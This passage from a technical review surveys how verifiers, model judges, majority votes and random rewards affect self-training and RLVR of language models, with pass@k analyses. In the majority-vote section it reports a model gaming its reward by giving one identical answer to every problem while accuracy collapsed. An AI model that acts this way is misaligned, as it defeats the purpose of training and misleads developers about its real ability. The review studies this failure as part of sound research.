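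Because an experiment measures the world, its verdict can contain information that was in neither the model nor the rules. Reasoning from existing texts, for example, cannot establish with certainty whether a new compound kills a bacterium. Even if the laws of physics determine the outcome, people know those laws, and the state of any particular bacterium, only through other measurements.

Simulators fall in between. A flight simulator computes an aircraft's path from equations and constants, and some of the constants come from wind tunnel tests. Running it adds no new measurements, but a model that trains against it can learn what engineers measured years earlier. Unit tests are similar, because running a program is computation, but the expected outputs may record facts such as tax rates.

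### Can computation create information?

There is a well-known argument that a loop without measurement can't produce anything new. Let $W$ stand for the facts of interest about the world, $X$ for the data that a model has learned from, and $Y$ for new text that someone produces from $X$ by any procedure, random or not. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W),$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Generating text, filtering it with a proof checker and training on the result are all processing. The output can't reveal more about the world than the original data and the rules of the checker did. The limit doesn't apply to a loop with experiments, because their results enter $Y$ without passing through $X$.

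In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept the theorem but object that it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out every strategy the trained AlphaZero program uses from the rules of chess and a short description of the training procedure, so the program would give them no new information. Anyone with less computing power can still gain new strategies by running the procedure for thousands of hours.

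They propose a measure for observers with limited time. Consider all programs $P$ that can predict the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and take the one with the smallest total

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The length of that program, $|P|$, is the epiplexity of the data, meaning how much structure the observer can learn from it. The other term measures what remains unpredictable.

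Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to their own state and their neighbours'. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates, using three rules that are equally simple to write down. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, but made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random for them. On rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, and these data had the highest epiplexity. So a short deterministic program can produce data from which a limited learner can learn a great deal, though it may also produce only noise.

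Finzi and colleagues did not study verified loops, but their reasoning also applies to them. Suppose a generator finds a proof once in a thousand attempts. The axioms already determined which attempt would succeed, but the model could not tell beforehand, so when the checker accepts the proof, the model gains about 10 bits it can use. The inequality constrains mathematics very little, since every theorem follows from the axioms. It matters much more in medicine, because even perfect reasoning from an incomplete record leaves some questions about a drug unanswered.

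This reply also supports self-judged loops, because a model judge computes too. A model that reasons for an hour and then trains on its conclusion has gained usable information without an external verifier. In principle, then, more computation by the model could replace everything an external verifier provides except what comes from measurement. In practice, a proof checker uses less computation than an hour of the model's own reasoning and is far more reliable.

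### Bits and credit

In a loop the size of the running example, the environment's verdicts can't have taught the model how to program, because 4,350 bits are too few to specify that ability. The model must have already had nearly all of it, or acquired it from something else in the training data. The limit depends on the number of attempts, so a developer can raise it by running more.

But the verifier's share of the bits doesn't determine its share of the improvement. Without the 3 bits per program, the model would train on its failures as well as its successes. The number of bits also doesn't show what the filter selects for. A filter that accepted only programs whose length in characters was a multiple of eight would also keep about one in eight and add 3 bits to each, but training on those programs would teach the model to write programs of those lengths.

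## What happens when the verifier or the model is swapped

Unlike a count of bits, a verifier's acceptance rates show whether it selects for correctness. Let $t$ be its rate for correct answers and $f$ its rate for wrong ones (the $a$ and $b$ of the earlier formula for filtering). If a fraction $p$ of the generator's answers is correct, and a fraction $p'$ of the accepted answers, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

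Filtering therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $t/f$.

A model judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9. If 20% of the attempts are correct, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, and 69% of the accepted answers are correct. If only 2% are correct, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 9 to 49, and only 16% of the accepted answers are correct. An exact verifier ($f = 0$) accepts only correct answers in both cases. It matters most where the generator is weakest, although it also has the fewest correct answers to keep there. At a 2% success rate, 8,000 attempts contain only 160.

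A good average can hide this problem. Suppose the generator's attempts succeed 50% of the time on half of the 1,000 programming problems and 2% of the time on the other half. With 8 attempts per problem, the same judge accepts 2,464 programs, and 76% of them are correct. But on the hard problems, where the generator has the most to learn, the judge accepts 72 correct programs and 392 wrong ones.

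The same errors affect reinforcement learning differently. A correct answer earns the reward with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, so in the simplest form of the update, the average push towards correct answers is multiplied by $t - f$. For this judge the factor is 0.8, however rare correct answers are. Individual updates are still noisy because at a 2% success rate the judge rewards more than five wrong answers for every correct one. If $t = f$, the average push is zero and the odds don't change either, so a reward unrelated to correctness shouldn't teach a model which answers are right.

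### No filter at all

The simplest swap removes the verifier. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) had two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each write a billion tokens of ordinary text. The prompt was either empty or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. They then trained each model on its own text and repeated the process for three rounds.

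The models got slightly worse in every version. The 7B model's average over six standard benchmarks fell from 59.9% to between 58.4% and 59.0% after three rounds, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3% to between 63.1% and 63.6%. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse, though here it was mild. Filtering by the model's own probabilities did little to help. In a one-round test on the 7B model, the researchers generated three times as much text and kept the third to which the model assigned the highest, lowest or middle probabilities. None of these filters raised the average above its starting point.

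The researchers also continued training on a billion tokens of real text to check that the training procedure itself wasn't at fault. This raised the 7B model's average to 60.6% with one collection of text and 66.3% with another. The control is less convincing for the 13B model, whose average stayed at about 65% with real text, compared with 64.5% after one round on its own text.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-training probably depends on human-designed pipelines, which bring in "external intelligence", but they didn't test one. Their models also generated general text rather than answers to problems, so most of the output had no right answer for a verifier to check.

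In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) varied the filter on a linear algebra task with right answers, computing the eigenvalues of a matrix. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples, and it came within 1% of the correct values for about 20% of new matrices. When they kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19%. The model could produce better answers but couldn't pick them out. Huang and colleagues had found that a language model's more probable answers are often better, so whether this kind of self-selection works seems to depend on the task.

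The researchers then trained new models from scratch on the generator's answers. Without a filter, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original training set, produced a model worse than the generator. With an exact filter, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried filters that accepted every good answer and a chosen share of the bad ones. The new model began to beat the generator once the filter rejected roughly half of the bad answers.

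That is a surprisingly loose filter. By the odds rule, only about a third of the answers it accepted were within 1%. The theory in the paper, which covers two-way classification with unlimited data, predicts that a retrained model becomes perfect if most accepted labels are right and always wrong if most are wrong. The break-even point comes when the generator's error rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+f/t},$$

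which is the odds rule solved for $p' = 1/2$. The eigenvalue model improved on data that would fail this test, perhaps because its bad answers were often close. About two thirds of the generator's answers came within 2%. A wrong label in two-way classification is as wrong as it can be, while a near miss can still teach a model something.

### A stronger judge isn't always a better one

In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of news articles with professional summaries. This model then summarised all the articles, and the researchers trained new copies of Llama-2 on selected summaries. One selection method scored each summary by its word overlap with the professional one. Copies trained on summaries selected this way always beat the model that wrote them. Copies trained on the highest-scoring eighth also beat a model trained on every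 professional summary.

The other two methods kept the summaries to which a model assigned the highest probability. Training produced a better summariser when that model was the generator itself, but selection by Llama-3 worked no better than chance, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator. The outcome depends on how well a verifier separates this generator's good answers from its bad ones, and skill at the task doesn't guarantee that. The self-selection result is not pure self-improvement, because most of the articles were new to the generator and, as Feng and colleagues point out, brought in information. They also note that the generator tended to pick examples that were easy to learn from.

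### Self-judging against exact answers

Qi and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a model judge and an exact verifier. They used Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out from people's statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. Each puzzle has one solution, so a program can check an answer exactly. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, made 8 attempts at each puzzle and judged each attempt 16 times.

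The researchers trained the model on pairs of answers to the same puzzle, one accepted and one rejected, making the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the comparison run, they used the known solution instead of the model's verdicts. They trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight.

Gemma solved 31.0% of the test puzzles at the start, 40.7% after one self-judged round, and 46.6% after one exact round. The self-judged round therefore gained 9.7 points, about 62% of the exact round's 15.6-point gain. This share was different for other models.

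| Model | Start | After one self-judged round | After one exact round | Share of the exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

These shares probably overstate the benefit of self-judging. For the Gemma models, the table gives the best result from four thresholds for agreement among the verdicts, and the 1B model got worse under the other three. The two runs also differ in more than accuracy, because self-judging discards answers on which the verdicts are split and so may leave fewer pairs to train on, or easier ones.

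The 62% is also surprisingly high for such a poor judge. On a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the untrained 4B model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so $t/f$ was about 1.24. If 62% of its attempts at the training puzzles were correct, as on test puzzles of the same size, filtering would have raised the share only to about 67%. The sample is small, so the true ratio could be higher. But some of the gain may also not have depended on the verdicts being right. The paper doesn't report a run with random verdicts, which would have tested this.

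The judge improved along with the generator. After one self-judged round, it accepted 31 of the 50 correct answers and 9 of the 50 wrong ones, a ratio of about 3.4. Further self-judged rounds helped much less than the better judging might suggest. The model reached 43.3% after two self-judged rounds and 44.1% after three, still below the 46.6% it reached after a single exact round. It reached 53.2% after one self-judged round followed by an exact round. Three self-judged rounds also barely changed pass@32, which was 78.8% compared with 78.0%, so the model mostly became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve in 32 attempts.

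The paper's introduction compares a larger figure for exact training, 53.3%, with the 40.7% from one self-judged round. The training recipes differ, since the 53.3% comes from two stages, first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. The like-for-like comparison varies the verifier at each stage.

| Verifier for 2–3 people | Self-judged for 4–5 people | Exact for 4–5 people |
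|---|---|---|
| Self-judged | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Exact | 48.0% | 53.3% |

This is a small version of the table of combinations that Lewontin recommended for causes that interact. Using exact answers for the easy puzzles added 3.2 points when the model judged the hard ones, but nothing when the hard ones had exact answers too. Using exact answers for the hard puzzles added 8.5 points when the model judged the easy ones and 5.3 when the easy ones had exact answers. This fits the odds rule, since the model was weaker on the hard puzzles, which were larger. But the larger puzzles also came last, so we can't tell from the table whether difficulty or order explains the difference.

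At 12 billion parameters, self-judging scored 52.8%, close to the 53.6% for exact answers. But the self-judging model also criticised and revised its answers for up to four rounds, while the exact run only filtered first attempts, so the two runs differed in both the judge and the way answers were produced. With plain self-judging the 12B model reached 51.1%, and the paper reports no run that combined revision with exact answers. Revision also needs a capable model. In 100 trials with the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 right ones wrong, while for the 1B model the numbers of corrections and new errors were nearly equal.

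### When a model can judge its own answers

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that avoids some of these complications. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers a model judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers, or $p' - p$ in the notation above. Researchers can calculate it before training, so it separates the judge's contribution from other effects of the update. For an exact verifier that accepts some correct answers, the gap is $1 - p$, the largest possible.

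When the researchers ran several rounds of training on school mathematics with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy after the first round rose by more than the gap could explain, because the models had also learned to put their answers in the format the test required. If the researchers had compared only the scores before and after training, they would have attributed this extra gain to the judge.

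Across several model families, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly any judging method, even when they could solve some of the problems. Larger models did better, and with a stable judging method, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew with the computing power used in the original training. The researchers swapped the judge and the generator separately within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. A larger judge widened the gap for a given generator, while a stronger generator narrowed it for a given judge because its mistakes were harder to spot. So $t$ and $f$ depend on both the judge and the generator, and a developer who improves the generator may need to improve the judge to keep the same ratio.

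A check that is easy in principle can still be too hard for a model. Checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than solving one, yet on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models gained anything from judging their own answers. Qwen-2 72B got 8.8% of its attempts right. Of the answers it accepted, 25.8% were right, compared with 100% if a few lines of code had done the checking.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, even the largest, which answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that knowing a fact and recognising it draw on the same training, so judging adds little. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate this explanation. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce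 it. But these tests mostly gave the models ready-made true and false statements. A model that judges its own output must reject wrong answers it already finds plausible, so it could recognise facts early and still filter its own answers poorly.

The gap also shrinks over repeated rounds. On school mathematics, it fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. Song and colleagues think this may happen because the judge misses rare correct answers and the model settles on wrong ones.

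### Training on the majority vote

A majority vote among a model's own answers can replace the judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. They compared this with the same reinforcement learning using known answers to assign rewards. They trained on three sets of problems and tested on competition problems outside those sets.

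For a while, training on the vote worked almost as well as training on known answers. On two of the training sets, the two methods' best test scores were essentially the same. On DAPO, the hardest and largest set, accuracy with the vote at first rose at a similar rate and reached about 75% of the level eventually reached with known answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy with known answers kept rising slowly.

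The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had learned to win every vote by giving the same answer to every problem. Its output became almost random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem. In the odds rule, both $t$ and $f$ had gone to 1, so the vote accepted every answer, right or wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues then had the original model vote on all the problems once, before training, and trained against those fixed answers. Training became stable and reached about the same level as the changing vote had at its best. The fixed answers contained all the original model's mistakes, so wrong labels alone can't explain the collapse, which also required a verifier that changed with the model. A fixed record of the model's own earlier answers avoids this weakness, as an answer key or a proof checker does.

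Two other remedies also worked. The researchers could stop training near peak performance by checking progress against known answers on 1% of the problems. Training only on the easiest third of the problems, selected by how strongly the votes agreed, delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of training with known answers on the full set. The vote is more reliable on easy problems, so training on them may be less likely to teach the model the trick instead of the task.

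All of these runs used one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This matters because the same model also improves when the reward is unrelated to the answers.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with GRPO under several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows its gains.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
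|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss has $t = f$, so it should have taught the model nothing about correctness. Rewarding wrong answers has $t = 0$, so it should have made the model worse. But the coin toss produced 74% of the gain from rewarding correct answers, and rewarding wrong answers produced 83%.

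The effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, also gained from most of the rewards. OLMo2-7B improved only with correct answers, and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct only with rewards that carried some information about correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of the Qwen2.5 models.

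Researchers have proposed at least three explanations. *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far training can move a token's probability from its earlier value. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. Once a token with a probability of 1% has risen past 1.2%, a high reward can't push it higher, but a low one can still push it down. A token at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit restrains it. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. For Qwen, the researchers single out a tendency to reason in program code. If answers reached that way are more often right, accuracy rises even though the reward carries no information.

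A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in earlier training. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. A model that has memorised a problem may need only a little further training to produce the answer. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the MATH training and validation problems are so similar.

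Other researchers think clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that the strength of the starting model matters more, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's probabilities are. This explanation is close to the sharpening theory, and as with sharpening, the model can also become more confident in a poor solution. The experiments behind these explanations used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

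### How good was the model to begin with?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, overstated the gains from training because their starting scores underestimated what the untrained models could do. They think training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat giving the untrained model a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

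*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the same group as *Spurious Rewards*, provides evidence for this. An irrelevant piece of text improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the standard Qwen prompt, without any training. If that figure is in percentage points, like the group's other figures, the improvement is nearly as large as the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards. The low starting score of 49.4% would then be due largely to a bad prompt rather than a lack of ability.

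*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test how well a model can perform without any feedback about correctness. In one experiment, two starting models trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. This isolates the effect of swapping the model unusually well, because in ordinary training each model writes its own answers, so swapping the model also changes the training data.

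In another experiment, the researchers gave OLMo-2 strings of random tokens in place of mathematics problems. Performance after training differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern. So the prompt, like the reward, is a possible source of information in these runs. A prompt that mentions mathematics can bring out mathematical habits, and random updates can then reinforce some of them.

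### Using random rewards as a control

Training with random rewards serves as a control for training with a verifier. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers and 21.4 when rewarded at random, so 7.7 points, or about a quarter of the gain, depended on the verifier's verdicts being right. OLMo2-7B improved only when rewarded for correct answers, so its whole gain depended on the verdicts. A verifier's contribution measured on one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

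Even this subtraction assumes that the two effects are additive, which they may not be. A model that has picked up the right format from random rewards might then learn more from correct ones, or have less left to learn. The result also depends on the test. On AIME 2025, where most of the gain from random rewards disappeared, the subtraction would attribute a larger share of whatever gain remained to the verdicts.

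In most of these comparisons, the external verifier was also more accurate because it had the answer key. The comparisons therefore show that accurate verdicts usually work better than a model's own, sometimes by a lot, but not that being external helps apart from accuracy. The fixed vote in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues comes closest to separating the effects of being external and being accurate. It was no more external than the changing vote, but it prevented the collapse because training couldn't alter it. A model judge that was as accurate as an answer key and stayed fixed during training might work as well as an external verifier.

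The experiment by Qi and colleagues would be a good one in which to test random verdicts as a control. Programs generate the puzzles, so contamination is less of a concern than with MATH-500, and the exact and self-judged results already exist for comparison. If random verdicts also raised Gemma 3 4B well above 31.0%, some of the 62% now credited to its judgment would be due to the training procedure.

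## Whether verified training takes a model beyond what it could already do

Training with random rewards can show how much of a gain depends on accurate verdicts, but not whether the trained model can do anything new. Researchers test for new abilities with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the starting model, given enough attempts, solves everything the trained model solves, training has only raised the chance of answers the starting model could already produce.

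For one problem, with a chance $p$ of success on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.001$ on each independent attempt, 1,000 attempts include at least one success 63% of the time. A model that almost always fails on one try may therefore still count as able to solve the problem if the test requires only one success in 1,000 attempts.

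Benchmarks average pass@k over many problems, so a trained model can score higher than its starting model with one attempt per problem but lower with a hundred. Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 14 attempts the starting model is slightly ahead, and with 100 it averages 99%, while the trained model can't get past 50%.

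### Where the curves cross

Much of the later work responds to an experiment by Yue and colleagues. They compared models before and after RLVR on six sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to AIME 2024, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1-8B. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two models that other groups had trained for competition problems led their starting models by nearly 30% on a single attempt, but they also lost their lead as the number of attempts grew. The pattern was the same for mathematics problems with pictures and for programming.

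The researchers also followed one model through training. Its single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, kept falling. On AIME 2024, the starting models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions solved. Trained models give less varied answers, which explains part of the decline, but sampling them more randomly to restore variety didn't close the gap with the starting models.

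Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR stays within the starting model's abilities, though they leave open whether much more training would change the result. If they are right, the starting model can already produce the solutions, and training with a verifier makes it more likely to do so.

Imitating a stronger model had a different effect. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its R1 model, and the resulting model stayed well above the original along the whole pass@k curve. But R1 had itself learned from verifiers. An ability that seems to have been in a starting model already may therefore have come from an earlier model's training with a verifier, and pass@k scores can't show whether it did.

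### Answers gained and lost

A model's average score can stay the same after training even if it solves some new problems and fails others it used to solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared results question by question, recording whether each model ever succeeded before and after training. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some generated puzzles, but only 256 for the OLMo model in the table.

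| Trained model | Solved before and after | Solved only after | Solved only before | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2, 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL is the most interesting case because its developers built it to show that long training extends a model's abilities, and four of them also worked on the study by Wu and colleagues.

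ProRL's ratio of losses to gains is about 3.6 to 1, largely because the starting model had solved 2,563 of the questions and failed on only 841, so it had many more to lose than to gain. After training, the model failed on 7% of the questions it had solved before and solved 6% of those it hadn't. Some of these changes are also due to chance. A model with a one-in-8,192 chance of solving a question per attempt will find a solution in 8,192 attempts only 63% of the time, so even an unchanged model would appear to gain some questions and lose others between two tests. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why losses outnumber gains for every model.

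The generated puzzles gave three different outcomes. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded on 96% of single attempts and the starting model on 12%, but both solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts. On leg-counting puzzles, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other types of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Its lead on those three is hard to attribute to abilities the starting model already had, since the starting model couldn't match it even with that many attempts.

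Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of problems, one with RLVR and the other by imitating written solutions. On Minerva, the RLVR model did better with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the imitation model did better with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). The starting model could therefore have learned to solve a wider range of problems than RLVR taught it to.

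### Longer training

*ProRL* objects that other groups stop training after a few hundred steps, before new abilities have time to appear. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, describes ProRL's gains as continuing over thousands of steps and reports adding a prolonged stage to its own model's training. *BroRL* (2025) instead increases the number of attempts at each problem in every update. Yue and colleagues had tried a modest increase, from 8 attempts to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one.

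Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides with a theory in which training first narrows a model's range and later widens it. A model computes a score $z_v$ for each token $v$, and the scores determine the probabilities $\pi(v)$. In a simplified version of GRPO, where an answer is a single token, one update changes the score on average by

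$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\,A(v)-\sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)\,A(u)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the update, and $A(v)$ is the advantage of token $v$, or how far its reward exceeds its group's average. Because the update is multiplied by $\pi(v)$, training has little effect on a token that the model rarely picks, however good that token is.

Their toy example has three choices: a common one that earns a reward, a rare one that earns more, and a common one that earns nothing. At first the model shifts from the worthless choice to the common good one, and the probability of the rare choice hardly changes. Once the common good choice dominates, the average reward is roughly what that choice earns. From then on, whenever the model tries the rare choice, it earns more than the average and the choice becomes more likely.

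A pass-or-fail verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, so the second stage is hard to get when the choices are complete solutions. The theory makes more sense for choices early in a solution, since some ways of starting may lead to a correct answer more often than others.

Evidence on the timing is mixed. Wu and colleagues found the opposite order on AIME 2025 and Minerva, where the range of solvable problems grew partway through training but ended smaller than it began. Yao and colleagues compared versions of the training algorithm by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems and testing it with 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary GRPO raised the score on AIME 2024 from 66.7% to 73.3% and left AIME 2025 at 46.7%. A version that learned only from worse-than-average answers reached 66.7% on AIME 2025, solving six more of the 30 problems than ordinary GRPO. This fits the earlier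 finding by Zhu's group that penalising wrong answers preserves variety. Both versions used the same verifier and starting model, so the training algorithm accounts for some of the widening or narrowing of a model's range.

### Long solutions from short steps

Training can also extend a model's range on problems with several steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 20% of the time, independently, it solves the whole problem only 0.03% of the time, or about once in 3,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% per step, it solves the problem 59% of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time before training.

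Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea on four artificial symbol systems, including a simplified Enigma cipher machine and a language of reversible knitting instructions. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps, using only problems that needed one operation and a verifier to mark the solutions. They then tested the models on problems that needed two to five operations.

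Of the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on those they could solve was about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they count a model as incapable if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. But 128 attempts aren't exhaustive. If all of them fail, the true success rate is probably below 2.3%, but it may not be zero. The model in the five-step example has a 96% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but also a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000. Someone who agrees with Yue's group could say that training made the model more likely to give an answer it could already produce.

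That description becomes less useful as solutions get longer. With 20 steps instead of five, the same improvement in each step raises the chance of success from about one in 100 trillion to 12%. No developer could sample enough attempts to find a correct solution at the original rate, so in practice the ability is new, even though training only made each step more reliable. That reliability came from the verifier's verdicts, but the new ability also depended on the models already being able to string steps together without any training on longer problems.

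Along with the improvement, Llama and Gemma got noticeably worse at some of the single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen mostly kept its skills.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Pass@k compares finished answers, so it can't show which changes within a solution make the difference. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for those changes by intervening while the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was writing. They had also trained a version of this model with GRPO, which raised single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

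The starting model wrote each solution, but wherever the two models' first choices of token differed, which happened at about 4% of tokens, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. This hybrid scored 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The inserted tokens had more influence than their 4% share suggests, because the starting model continued from each one, and the hybrid's solutions were nearly twice as long as the starting model's own.

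Making the starting model open with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, recovered 35% of the gain. Later word choices mattered more, but the researchers couldn't reproduce them with simple rules. For example, the trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the starting model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, most of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording.

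The researchers also tested the sharpening account by sampling from the starting models in a way that strongly favours the answers to which they already assign the highest probability. On MATH-500 this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RLVR, depending on the model. On the harder AIME problems it brought no consistent improvement, but it also left more solutions without a final answer, so this isn't a clean test. Still, the result suggests that on hard problems a model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a verifier's verdicts, even if the model can write 96% of a good solution unaided.

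With 256 attempts, the trained model had lost its lead, scoring 61.4% against the starting model's 61.6%. The hybrid reached 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the starting model could be chance. Zhang and colleagues warn that these results don't prove that training creates solutions the starting model couldn't have produced. But they do weaken the inference, drawn from the crossing curves, that training taught the model nothing useful for hard problems. A trained model may have learned choices that help on problems neither model solves reliably, yet do no better than its starting model at 256 attempts because its answers have become too alike.

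### Help with problems the model never solves

RLVR gets the least training signal from problems that a model never solves, yet solving those problems would show a new ability. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this by using a teacher's solutions. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. They then had a teacher write solutions to ten problems that the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it hadn't solved at all, and trained the model to imitate those solutions. Next, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems near the limit of the model's ability. They ran this cycle three times.

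Across five models and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved, summed across models. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 they had solved before.

The verifier doesn't fully explain that result, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model hadn't found. Twenty examples per cycle is very little data, but it may have been enough for the model to start producing correct solutions that the verifier could reward. The comparison with plain RLVR doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of choosing problems more carefully.

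The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 and 12.2% of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts. On the same 60 problems with the same number of attempts, Zhang and colleagues measured 63.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model half the size. A poor prompt or a limit on answer length may have lowered the larger model's scores. If so, the model could already solve some of the 226 problems before training, and part of the curriculum's gain came from compensating for the test conditions. Chandak and colleagues also complained about low starting scores in other studies of RLVR.

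### What hundreds of attempts measure

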